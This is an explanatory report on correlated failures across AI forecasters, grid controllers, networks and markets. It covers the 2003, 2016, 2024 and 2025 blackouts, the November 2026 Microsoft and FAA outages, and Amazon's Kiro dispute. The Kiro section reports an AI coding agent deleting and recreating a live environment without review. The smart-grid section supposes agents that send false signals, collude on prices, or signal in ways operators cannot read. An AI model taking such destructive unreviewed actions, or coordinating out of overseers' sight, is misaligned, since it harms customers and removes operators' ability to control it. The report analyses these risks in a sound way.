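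AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen surprises every forecaster. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human range comes from earlier research.

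The effect on a combined forecast is easy to calculate. If N equally good forecasters have errors with correlation c, the typical error of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's error, is:

√(c + (1 − c)/N)

Averaging three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 removes only 8% of a single forecaster's error. With a correlation of 0.2, it would remove 32%. Even averaging 20 forecasters would remove only 12% if the correlation were 0.77.

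None of these tests involved a controller on a grid or a network. The quiz questions test knowledge that language models learn from much the same text. Two utilities train their demand models on data from different customers, so those models may well share fewer errors than language models do. The evidence applies more directly to agents built on language models, and it gives little reason to treat a second agent's agreement as an independent check.

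### Trading agents on a smart grid

Shared signals and chains of reactions can occur together. Darius and colleagues construct a scenario on a "smart grid", where AI agents manage homes, trade electricity and help run control rooms. A favourable weather forecast, the shared signal, leads several trading programs to buy electricity at the same time. The price rises slightly. Programs that follow price trends then buy too, news services report the rise, and still more programs respond to the news. Eventually the price no longer reflects the cost of generation or real demand, and it may fall suddenly. In a related case in August 2007, sales by some hedge funds caused losses at others that held similar shares.

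Programs that buy when prices are low and sell when they are high would dampen the swing. Darius and colleagues argue that a mixture of these programs, trend-followers and programs that deliberately send false signals could instead produce an unpredictable series of booms and crashes. They also describe pricing programs that learn to match one another's increases without any agreement, which is easier when several competitors buy the same program from one supplier. This harms customers by raising their bills, but it does not interrupt their service.

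In another scenario, agents learn to coordinate by exchanging signals they invent themselves. The study cites research in which agents that sent messages only when needed communicated 30–40% less, with no loss of voltage stability. But people may be unable to read such signals, and coordination learned under familiar conditions may fail during a disturbance. Operators would then see the voltage falling without knowing which agent had sent the misleading signal.

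These scenarios are hypothetical and assume far more autonomy than utilities give AI today. The study gives no probability for any of them. The herding scenario has the best support, because researchers have observed similar behaviour in energy markets during crises. A price swing would cause a blackout only if the wrong prices left power stations or batteries unable to deliver when the grid needed them.

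### When many agents share one model

Nagaraj and Lee ask how much risk remains when an organisation adds more agents. They measure this risk by the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Suppose each agent's own mistakes cost $1 per period on average, and a flaw in the shared model strikes in 0.5% of periods and costs every agent $100. The expected loss is $1.50 per agent. But the flaw accounts for half of the worst 1% of periods, so the average loss in those periods approaches $51 per agent as the fleet grows. If the flaws struck each agent independently, their costs would average out in a large fleet, and the figure would fall towards $1.50.

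In one of the monograph's simulations, a single agent needed a cushion of $2,245 against bad outcomes. With 256 independent agents, the cushion fell to $153 per agent, but with 256 agents that shared a model, it fell only to $782 per agent. All the numbers in the monograph are illustrative, and it states that nobody has yet estimated the real ones.

Some harm cannot be undone, as when the recipient of a large payment will not return it. The paper proves that detection and the ability to reverse actions cannot bring the risk of such harm down to an acceptable level. Only prevention can, which means removing the agent's ability to take the action or ending the shared dependence.

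The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action and that every control other than prevention comes too late. It therefore shows what happens without review, not that review is useless.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this limit and explain how it weakens their result. In their example, irreversible payments alone make the average loss in the worst 1% of cases at least $29,708, while the organisation will accept only $2,500. If reviewers can block a share q of these payments, the minimum falls to (1 − q) times $29,708. Blocking 90% lowers it to $2,971, which is still too high. Blocking 92% lowers it to $2,377, so the proof no longer rules out relying on review, though the actual loss could still exceed $2,500.

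In a separate simulation, reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but can examine only a limited number. Even with as much review as possible, about 6.6 irreversible payments get through per 10,000 sessions, which would be about 660 a year for an organisation with a million sessions annually. The case for prevention is therefore strongest where agents act very often and one action can do great damage.

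Operators can reverse many actions on grids and networks by closing a switch again or restoring an old configuration, but the consequences may still be permanent. Reconnecting a district does not repair a burned-out transformer or undo the harm to a patient whose medical equipment lost power.

### Does variety among operators already protect?

A serious objection is that grids, networks and markets have many operators with different equipment, data and habits, so a fault in one utility's model should leave the others working. Large utilities do build their own models, and in RAND's game the cautious players without AI kept the market stable as long as there were enough of them. The calculation for 20 controllers also shows how much protection independent errors would give.

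However, the number of operators can be misleading if many buy from the same supplier. The table below again assumes that every model is wrong in 1% of hours and that different models fail independently.

| Models shared by 20 controllers | Chance that at least 10 are wrong | Chance that all 20 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2, with 10 controllers each | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
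| 4, with 5 controllers each | 6 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10, with 2 controllers each | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 10^20 |
| 20 | 2 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^40 |

Moving from one supplier to two makes losing all 20 controllers much less likely, but doubles the chance of losing half of them. If losing ten is enough to bring down the grid, two suppliers are worse than one. Four suppliers give real protection, though far less than one would expect from 20 separate operators.

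Suppliers may also depend on one another. Reed and colleagues describe an AI supply chain in which major cloud providers offer ready-made AI that other companies adapt and sell on, sometimes through several firms in turn. No one in the chain fully understands the whole system. Two utilities could buy from different companies and unknowingly rely on the same underlying model. In British finance, outside suppliers already provide more than half of the AI systems whose failure would be most serious, although that figure does not show how many firms share each supplier.

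Using different models does not prevent them from failing together when they share a faulty input, such as the bad file that made two versions of Cloudflare's software fail. Nagaraj and Lee describe a theoretical case in which every agent has its own model and independent faults, but the agents still fail together if they copy one another more under stress.

Competition may gradually reduce the variety of models in use. Suppose 20 operators have each built their own model, each wrong in 1% of hours, and a supplier offers one that is wrong in only 0.5%. Each operator has good reason to buy it. But once they all do, all 20 are wrong at the same time for about 44 hours a year. With their own models, if the errors were independent, even ten of them would practically never have been wrong at once.

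## Blackouts in which automatic systems acted on a wrong picture

Four power grid disturbances between 2003 and 2025 show how automatic equipment can spread a fault when it acts on wrong information about the grid. Two of them, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, became blackouts that each affected about 50 million people. The other two, in California in 2016 and Virginia in 2024, did little harm, but each time the grid lost more than a gigawatt of generation or demand within seconds. The equipment followed fixed rules, and there is no evidence that AI played a part in any of the four.

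Many devices measured the voltage on their own wires correctly. They then followed rules that suited their owners or an older grid, and hundreds of them did so at the same moment.

### Ohio, August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the northeastern United States and into Ontario. It affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

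The Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes two software failures that left people unaware of the danger. One involved a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from meter readings and a map of which lines are in service. For example, if the map shows three identical lines sharing 1,200 MW, each meter should read about 400 MW. If one line has failed but is still on the map, the meters read 600, 600 and zero, and no solution fits both the readings and the map.

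The estimator belonged to MISO, the organisation that oversaw grid reliability in the area. Soon after noon, the estimator stopped giving valid results because its map still included a failed line in Indiana. An analyst corrected the map but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. By the time someone noticed, another line had failed and the map was out of date again. The estimator was not fully working again until about two minutes before the final cascade began.

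The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose lines failed next, stalled at 2:14 p.m. and gave no sign that it had stopped. When the main server failed about half an hour later, a backup took over with the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes after that. Technicians restarted the server without checking with the operators that the alarms worked. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, even when outside callers reported trouble.

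Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had not cut back, and their load moved to other lines. At 4:05 a relay disconnected another major line, although the line had no short circuit. The relay divided voltage by current, and a very low result normally indicates a short circuit, but the line's overload and low voltage gave the same result. The cascade then took about seven minutes.

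The estimator's map and the operators' picture were out of date. The relay had accurate readings but applied a rule that was wrong for those conditions. An hour passed between the first tree contact and the relay's error, and the Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in that time could have prevented the blackout. But nobody at FirstEnergy had the information to justify such a drastic step. The Task Force listed inadequate awareness of the grid's condition among its four groups of causes, alongside inadequate tree trimming. Requiring a person to approve automatic actions would have added little that afternoon, because that person would have relied on the same alarms, which were silent. The same would be true of someone supervising an AI controller.

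### California, August 2016

Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to the grid's alternating current. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire broke out in Southern California's Cajon Pass, near five major transmission lines, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2017). The fire caused short circuits on the lines, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped, much of it far from the flames.

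*The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, a blog post by the energy engineers' non-profit ESIG, gives two reasons for the loss. Some inverters responded to false, almost instantaneous frequency readings. Others were set to stop output whenever voltage left the range of 90% to 110% of normal.

A short circuit can make an inverter misread the grid's frequency. At 60 hertz, one cycle of the voltage wave lasts 16.7 milliseconds. Suppose a short circuit delays the wave by a twelfth of a cycle, or 1.4 milliseconds, while the true frequency stays at 60 hertz. An inverter that times only that cycle measures 18.1 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 55 hertz, a sign of a grid near collapse. An inverter that times ten cycles, including the delayed one, gets 59.5 hertz.

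The frequency reading was therefore wrong from the start, while the voltage settings had become outdated. Disconnecting solar plants during a voltage dip made sense when solar power was too small to matter to the grid, but by 2016 it removed as much generation as a large power station. As in any common-cause failure, the plants shared the same settings, so many disconnected together, within a fraction of a second and too fast for anyone to intervene. The rest of the grid made up the shortfall.

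The repair was straightforward once engineers had found the cause. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) led to new advice on settings, and the Washington Examiner's *Grid watchdog raises alarm over solar panel problems* reported that manufacturers were recommending changes to their inverters. But related failures continued. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, by WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, records losses of 1,046, 532 and 698 MW in three disturbances between March and May 2024. In each case, protective equipment had cleared the original fault correctly.

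### Virginia, July 2024

In the 2024 disturbance, the grid lost demand instead of generation. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried three times from each end to put it back into service, which is common practice because many faults disappear by themselves. Because this fault was permanent, the sequence produced six short circuits in 82 seconds.

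NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that each short circuit cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds. The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total.

Data centres have batteries that take over during such dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until a person reconnects them. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. Of the roughly 1,500 MW of demand lost in total, about 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours.

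The automatic systems counted the dips correctly from up-to-date measurements, but wrongly treated three dips as evidence of an unreliable supply. All three came from one broken line, which the grid's equipment had promptly isolated each time. The counting rule and the reconnection rule were each reasonable, but together they turned a routine fault into a large loss of demand. Operators had no realistic chance to work this out in sixteen seconds.

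With less demand on the grid, frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 hertz, and voltage rose to 7% above normal. Operators disconnected capacitors, which raise voltage, to bring it back down. The data centres had backup power, and NERC reports no loss of service elsewhere.

A larger event followed in the same area on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid there, a single fault led data centres to disconnect 2,970 MW. This raised the voltage, which led others to disconnect another 1,099 MW. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. The second wave was the start of a cascade, but each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of only 0.37 MW in the second, well below the level at which a cascade sustains itself. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

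Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the buildings disconnected together. He proposes dropping the counters that keep a building off the grid for hours, and asks utilities to publish how their lines reconnect so data centres can choose compatible settings. The federal energy regulator has ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for such loads by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances until 2027.

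### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first on the continental European grid in which rising voltage and the disconnection of power plants reinforced each other. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to several interacting causes. The published findings do not mention AI.

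The explanation depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors without doing useful work. Voltage rises when the grid has more reactive power than its equipment absorbs. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, while lightly loaded ones produce it. A grid with lightly loaded lines therefore needs other equipment to absorb the surplus.

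Conventional power stations can automatically absorb reactive power to lower the voltage, but only ten were providing this service that day, and few of them were in the south, where much of the solar power was. Some of the ten also fell short of what the rules required. Operators had to switch Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced, regardless of the voltage.

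Because these plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, they made voltage swings worse. At the highest setting in EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power for each megawatt it generates. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 fewer megavars, which raises voltage. The lighter load on the lines raises it further.

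In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage twice swung back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but both steps reduced the load on lines, which raised the voltage. They had also switched off some reactors because voltage dipped during the swings. By 12:32 the swings had ended and the voltage was below 420 kV, within Spain's limit of 435 kV. The cascade then developed as follows, according to ENTSO-E and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

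| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output; small wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | About 700 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
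| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts | Further plants disconnect |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The links to Morocco and the alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Further plants disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses | All remaining generation |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and led more plants to disconnect. A local reading may be a poor guide to the state of the whole grid, as the Granada transformer shows. The voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, Modern Power Systems reports, but the voltage on its 220 kV side was high enough to activate the overvoltage protection. EPRI attributes this to voltage on the main grid changing too fast for the transformer's automatic adjustment, which has built-in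 delays. The protection probably responded to a real local overvoltage, even though the main grid was still within its limit.

Other plants disconnected too early because their owners had set the protection to trip below the required voltage or left out a delay that would have kept the plant connected through a brief spike. The rules also left almost no margin, because Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kV and some plants had to stay connected only up to that voltage.

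Automatic load shedding responded to a real fall in frequency but made matters worse. Disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so voltage rose further. Power Magazine reports that the scheme worked exactly as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, not a cascade driven by high voltage.

The grid collapsed 84 seconds after 12:32:00 and 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time. They also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied, according to pv magazine. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage from the final report noting that voltage was more than 10%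 above normal for 16 seconds, while the official scale for grid incidents counts a violation only after 30 seconds.

Earlier that morning, operators had more time but may not have had current information about the grid. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions. In one ten-minute period, operators switched off 17 reactors and reconnected five lines. Programs that check whether a grid can survive another fault typically run every five to fifteen minutes, so rapid switching can make their results out of date. EPRI could not establish which programs the Spanish control room used or what they showed. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and companies like them have an interest in how much blame falls on the grid operator.

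Owners of several plants told the panel they had no fault recordings, so the cause of some early disconnections remains unknown, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026). The panel did not assign liability. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against the grid operator and power companies, Bialek reports.

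Restoring power took until 00:22 the next morning in Portugal and about 04:00 in Spain. Crews drew power from France and Morocco and started plants that could run without the grid, each supplying a small area that they later joined to others. Power Peak Digest counts eight such areas in Spain by 15:30. Several attempts failed, so crews brought in power from neighbouring regions. Uncontrollable solar output made the small areas unstable. Telephone systems failed at some distribution companies and power plants, and the panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup for communications, independent of public networks.

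### What a learned controller might have changed

No investigation has examined how a learned controller would have performed in these events, so the comparisons here are inferences. The case for a learned controller is strongest in the Iberian blackout, where a model trained on voltage records might have detected that the grid was becoming unusually sensitive that morning and connected reactors early. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. However, the response mainly lacked speed, which requires automation but not learning. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically, and a fixed rule based on measured voltage can do that.

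A learned controller could also have made things worse in Spain. If its designers had rewarded it for stopping the swings, it might have reconnected lines and cut solar output as the operators did, but faster. Its training data would have contained no cascade of this kind on the European grid. Grid operators could not monitor many of the rooftop solar systems that disconnected, so those systems would have been missing from the controller's inputs too.

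In Ohio, a model that had learned the usual pattern of alarms might have flagged their absence during a busy afternoon, if it ran on separate computers. A simple test signal every minute would have revealed the alarm failure more reliably. A learned controller using the estimator's outdated map could have done real damage, for example by sending power towards a line that was out of service.

A model trained on recordings of short circuits could probably help the California inverters distinguish a sudden shift in the voltage wave from a real fall in frequency, but timing more cycles works about as well. The fixed rule was also easier to repair than a neural network would have been, because engineers could find the setting and tell every manufacturer what to change.

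Better prediction might have made no difference in Virginia. Suppose a data centre's model correctly estimates a 1% chance that the next dip will cause $1 million of damage, while moving to backup power costs $1,000. The expected damage is $10,000, so the model recommends leaving the grid. Every neighbouring data centre with the same costs gets the same recommendation. To recommend otherwise, the model would have to account for what happens to the grid when they all leave, and its owner has little reason to pay for that unless a rule or contract requires it.

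## Network outages and changes made by AI agents

Two network failures in November 2026 spread in much the same way as the blackouts. At Microsoft, software moved traffic away from failing servers and overloaded the ones that still worked. A day later, new routers flooded an old network at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which halted departures nationwide for about four hours. Both organisations said they had found no AI cause. The best-known outage in which an AI agent did make the change happened at Amazon in December 2025. It did far less damage, and Amazon denies that AI was at fault.

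### Microsoft's outage of 12 November

Requests to Microsoft 365, a set of email and office services, pass through gateway servers that send each one to the right place. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a defective fix on these servers. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* describes the result as lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource while others wait. Under certain workloads, so many tasks were waiting that a server ran out of resources and stopped responding.

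Microsoft's tests had missed the defect. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, but the problem is worse on machines with more cores. The fix reached all the gateway servers over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without visible trouble.

It was therefore incorrect from the start, but did no harm until conditions changed. On 11 November, an unrelated problem took offline nearly 14% of the capacity of the gateway that served Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway. Microsoft runs two gateway systems of different design so that services can switch between them in an emergency, and traffic routinely moves from one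 to the other.

An example with invented numbers shows why the combination mattered. Suppose 100 servers share 10,000 requests a second, and each locks up above 130. If 14 servers are missing, the others receive about 116 each. If Teams adds 1,500 requests a second while all 100 servers are working, each receives 115. Both loads are safe. But if both changes happen together, each remaining server receives about 134, and servers start to lock up. Once ten more have failed, the remaining 76 receive about 151 each.

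Users lost access from 16:20 UTC, as North American traffic approached its peak. Software redirected requests from failed servers to working ones, and in less than two hours more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's later, fuller report, gives that figure for North America only. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate fault stopped them from working, and the outage became global.

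It took Microsoft until 19:20 to establish that it was short of servers and not facing a surge in demand. Its usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old. Servers that came back online failed again under the backlog of traffic, much as happened at Amazon in October 2025. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a patch, restart it again and return it to use. The main disruption ended at 16:10 the next day, after almost 24 hours.

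The outage was systemic. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations and a return to paper records in parts of Britain's health service. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists the planned repairs, including smaller failure zones, separate pools of gateway capacity and a different way of distributing traffic. These repairs would also help contain an outage caused by a different defect.

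### The FAA's ground stop of 13 November

The FAA's network carries radar data and radio communications between remote sites and the centres where controllers direct aircraft. The contractor L3Harris owns and operates the network, and has been replacing its copper lines with optical fibre and installing new routers.

FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install a router at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and again had difficulty, because the fibre line had a fault he did not know about. He eventually forced the change through. This flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread across the network.

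A flood like this can sustain itself if routers repeat the messages they receive and a loop in the network keeps returning them. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described such a loop to senators. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made its older equipment unstable and disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centres. L3Harris cut off El Dorado and a site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. The FAA also switched off broadcasting on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

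Some radar and radio links kept working, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The ground stop resembles load shedding on a power grid, because the FAA stopped departures to protect the flights that controllers were still handling. The outage was still a systemic failure, since work at one remote site disabled a service for the whole country.

News reports of the stop's length range from four hours to nearly five. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) reports that the stop was ordered at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time and ended at 8:15 p.m., 4 hours and 21 minutes later. The longer figures seem to be measured from about 3:30 p.m., when the trouble began.

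The cancellation counts also differ mainly in what they include. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations by all operators on 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines. FlightAware, a flight-tracking company, counted 9,132, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. FlightAware's count probably leaves out most smaller operators, since it is so close to the FAA's figure for major airlines. NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026) gives about 9,200 for that Friday and over 6,150 for Saturday, when many aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* gives a total of more than 18,000 over three days. The FAA cautions that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation on the 13th.

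There was still no final finding on the cause in early December. Bedford said the cause was a bad installation on a faulty line. Duffy blamed the way L3Harris had configured and placed the router, which he said was sound. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper division made the new routers, said they had not failed.

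These explanations may all be partly true, because a router can work as designed and still send messages that older equipment cannot handle. On 2 December, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He and L3Harris also disagreed about whether the company had given the government access to the network logs.

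AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that a senator asked why this installation had failed after 68 others had gone smoothly. Those 68 successes were weaker evidence of safety than they may appear. If each installation had an independent 1% chance of causing a flood, there would be about an even chance of 68 in a row without one. L3Harris expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, and at that rate about 36 of them would cause a flood.

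### AI and the pace of patching

*Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with cyber activity or AI agents. According to El Cronista, the company's full report also ruled out the use of AI tools, although the article does not specify whether that covers how engineers wrote the July fix. On 14 November, before investigators knew the root cause, Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". He, Duffy and L3Harris have since given explanations that involve routers, cables and a technician's decision and do not mention AI.

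A separate claim is that AI makes maintenance errors more likely by speeding up patching. If AI tools find software flaws faster, companies have to install more fixes, perhaps with less time to test each one. If 1 change in 10,000 causes an outage, a company that goes from 20,000 changes a year to 40,000 can expect four outages a year instead of two, unless its changes also become safer. But installing fixes more slowly gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

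The argument is plausible, but the November failures give it little support. Microsoft introduced its defect in a fix, but the company's account doesn't link the fix to a flaw found by AI or to a rushed schedule. A slower release probably wouldn't have caught the defect, since it lay dormant for more than three months. More realistic tests would have had a better chance. L3Harris was replacing a copper line that was going out of service, which is unrelated to AI.

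The closest evidence comes from Amazon, which had noticed a "trend of incidents" involving changes made with the help of generative AI, among other factors, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2026) in March 2026. Amazon replied that only one of the recent outages on its retail site had involved an AI tool, that none had involved AI-written code, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims. The original report also covered software changes in general, not patching specifically. A proper test would compare the share of changes that cause outages before and after a company adopts AI tools, among changes of similar difficulty.

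### The Kiro dispute

In mid-December 2025, some AWS customers could not use Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking what they spend on Amazon's cloud services. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, linked the 13-hour disruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* summarizes the newspaper's account in detail. According to that account, engineers had allowed Kiro to make some changes on its own, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which a program runs.

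AWS employees said the company often gave its AI tools the same permissions as human operators. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case. The agent therefore acted without review, although people had assigned it the task.

Amazon calls the interruption brief and attributes it to user error in the form of a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which a person or program acts). By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon does not dispute that Kiro took part, but it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

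The incident affected only one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. The damage was contained, unlike in the AWS outage of October 2025. Amazon later required peer review for access to production, the live systems customers use.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* links a second outage to another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that in both cases engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the second disruption had not affected any customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the disruption occurred elsewhere in the company. The public accounts don't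 describe what the agent did, so this case is much weaker evidence than the first.

Amazon has confirmed that before one of the retail outages in early 2026, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool had no authority to make changes, and the engineer could have rejected its advice. Amazon does not say whether anyone else checked the change or how much of the disruption it caused, but acknowledges that its systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

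### Is "user error" an alternative to "AI error"?

According to the Financial Times, the Kiro outage happened because an agent chose a destructive action and its permissions allowed that action without a second person's approval. If either had been different, the service would probably have stayed up. The outage can therefore be attributed to both "user error" in the permissions and "AI error" in the agent's choice.

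The expected number of such outages is:

number of tasks × share with excessive permissions × share of those in which the agent does something destructive

Suppose agents carry out 1,000 repair tasks a week. In 2% of them, the agent could take down a live service without approval, and it does so in one of every 500 such tasks. That amounts to about two outages a year. Halving either share would halve the number of outages, regardless of which one the company considers the cause.

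Amazon's best argument is that the same misconfigured role could have caused problems with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. Correcting the role protects against all of them, whereas retraining Kiro would leave the role misconfigured. But this does not show that an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted the environment. Deleting and recreating is a common way to repair a test system, and Kiro may not have taken into account that customers were using this one. Finding out would require the agent's records.

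Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public replies include no error rates that would let outsiders check this. Even if agents and engineers make mistakes equally often per task, giving agents more tasks without review would lead to more unreviewed mistakes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro. Amazon's new peer review requirement should reduce the risk as use grows, if reviewers can keep up.

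The retail outage is harder to attribute purely to user error. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, but in its own account, an engineer trusted wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki. Amazon's systems then let the resulting mistake spread. Updating the wiki would remove the source of that advice, while limiting how far one change can spread would also contain mistakes by engineers who never consulted an AI tool.

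## Trading failures and what they show about AI in markets

The record of failures by unreviewed software in markets is longer than the record of mistakes by AI agents on networks. In August 2007, hedge funds that used similar models lost money at the same time. In May 2010, a program selling futures helped set off a crash across the US stock market. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The property company Zillow lost a similar sum in one quarter of 2021 after paying too much for houses.

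None of these failures involved a language model, and only the 2010 crash disrupted a whole market. Research on AI traders is recent and consists mainly of theory and laboratory experiments. It suggests that AI traders may make markets calmer in ordinary times but speed up selling in a crisis.

### Hedge funds with similar models, August 2007

Quantitative hedge funds choose shares by formula. Many are "market-neutral", meaning they buy shares that their model ranks highly and sell borrowed shares that it ranks poorly, so a rise or fall in the whole market roughly cancels out. In the week of 6 August 2007, these funds lost heavily. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% that month. On 7 and 8 August, the stock market as a whole moved relatively little,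 and other types of hedge fund reported no major losses.

Khandani and Lo suggest that someone closed one or more large portfolios in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it owns, which lowers their price, and buying back the shares it had borrowed and sold, which raises theirs. Any other fund whose model had picked the same shares therefore lost money on both. Some of these funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses at the rest.

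Borrowing made small price changes dangerous. In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) simulate a fund that chose shares by comparing their price with the company's book value and held $8 of positions for each dollar of its own. Between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August, the fund would have lost only 3% of the value of its positions, but 24% of its capital.

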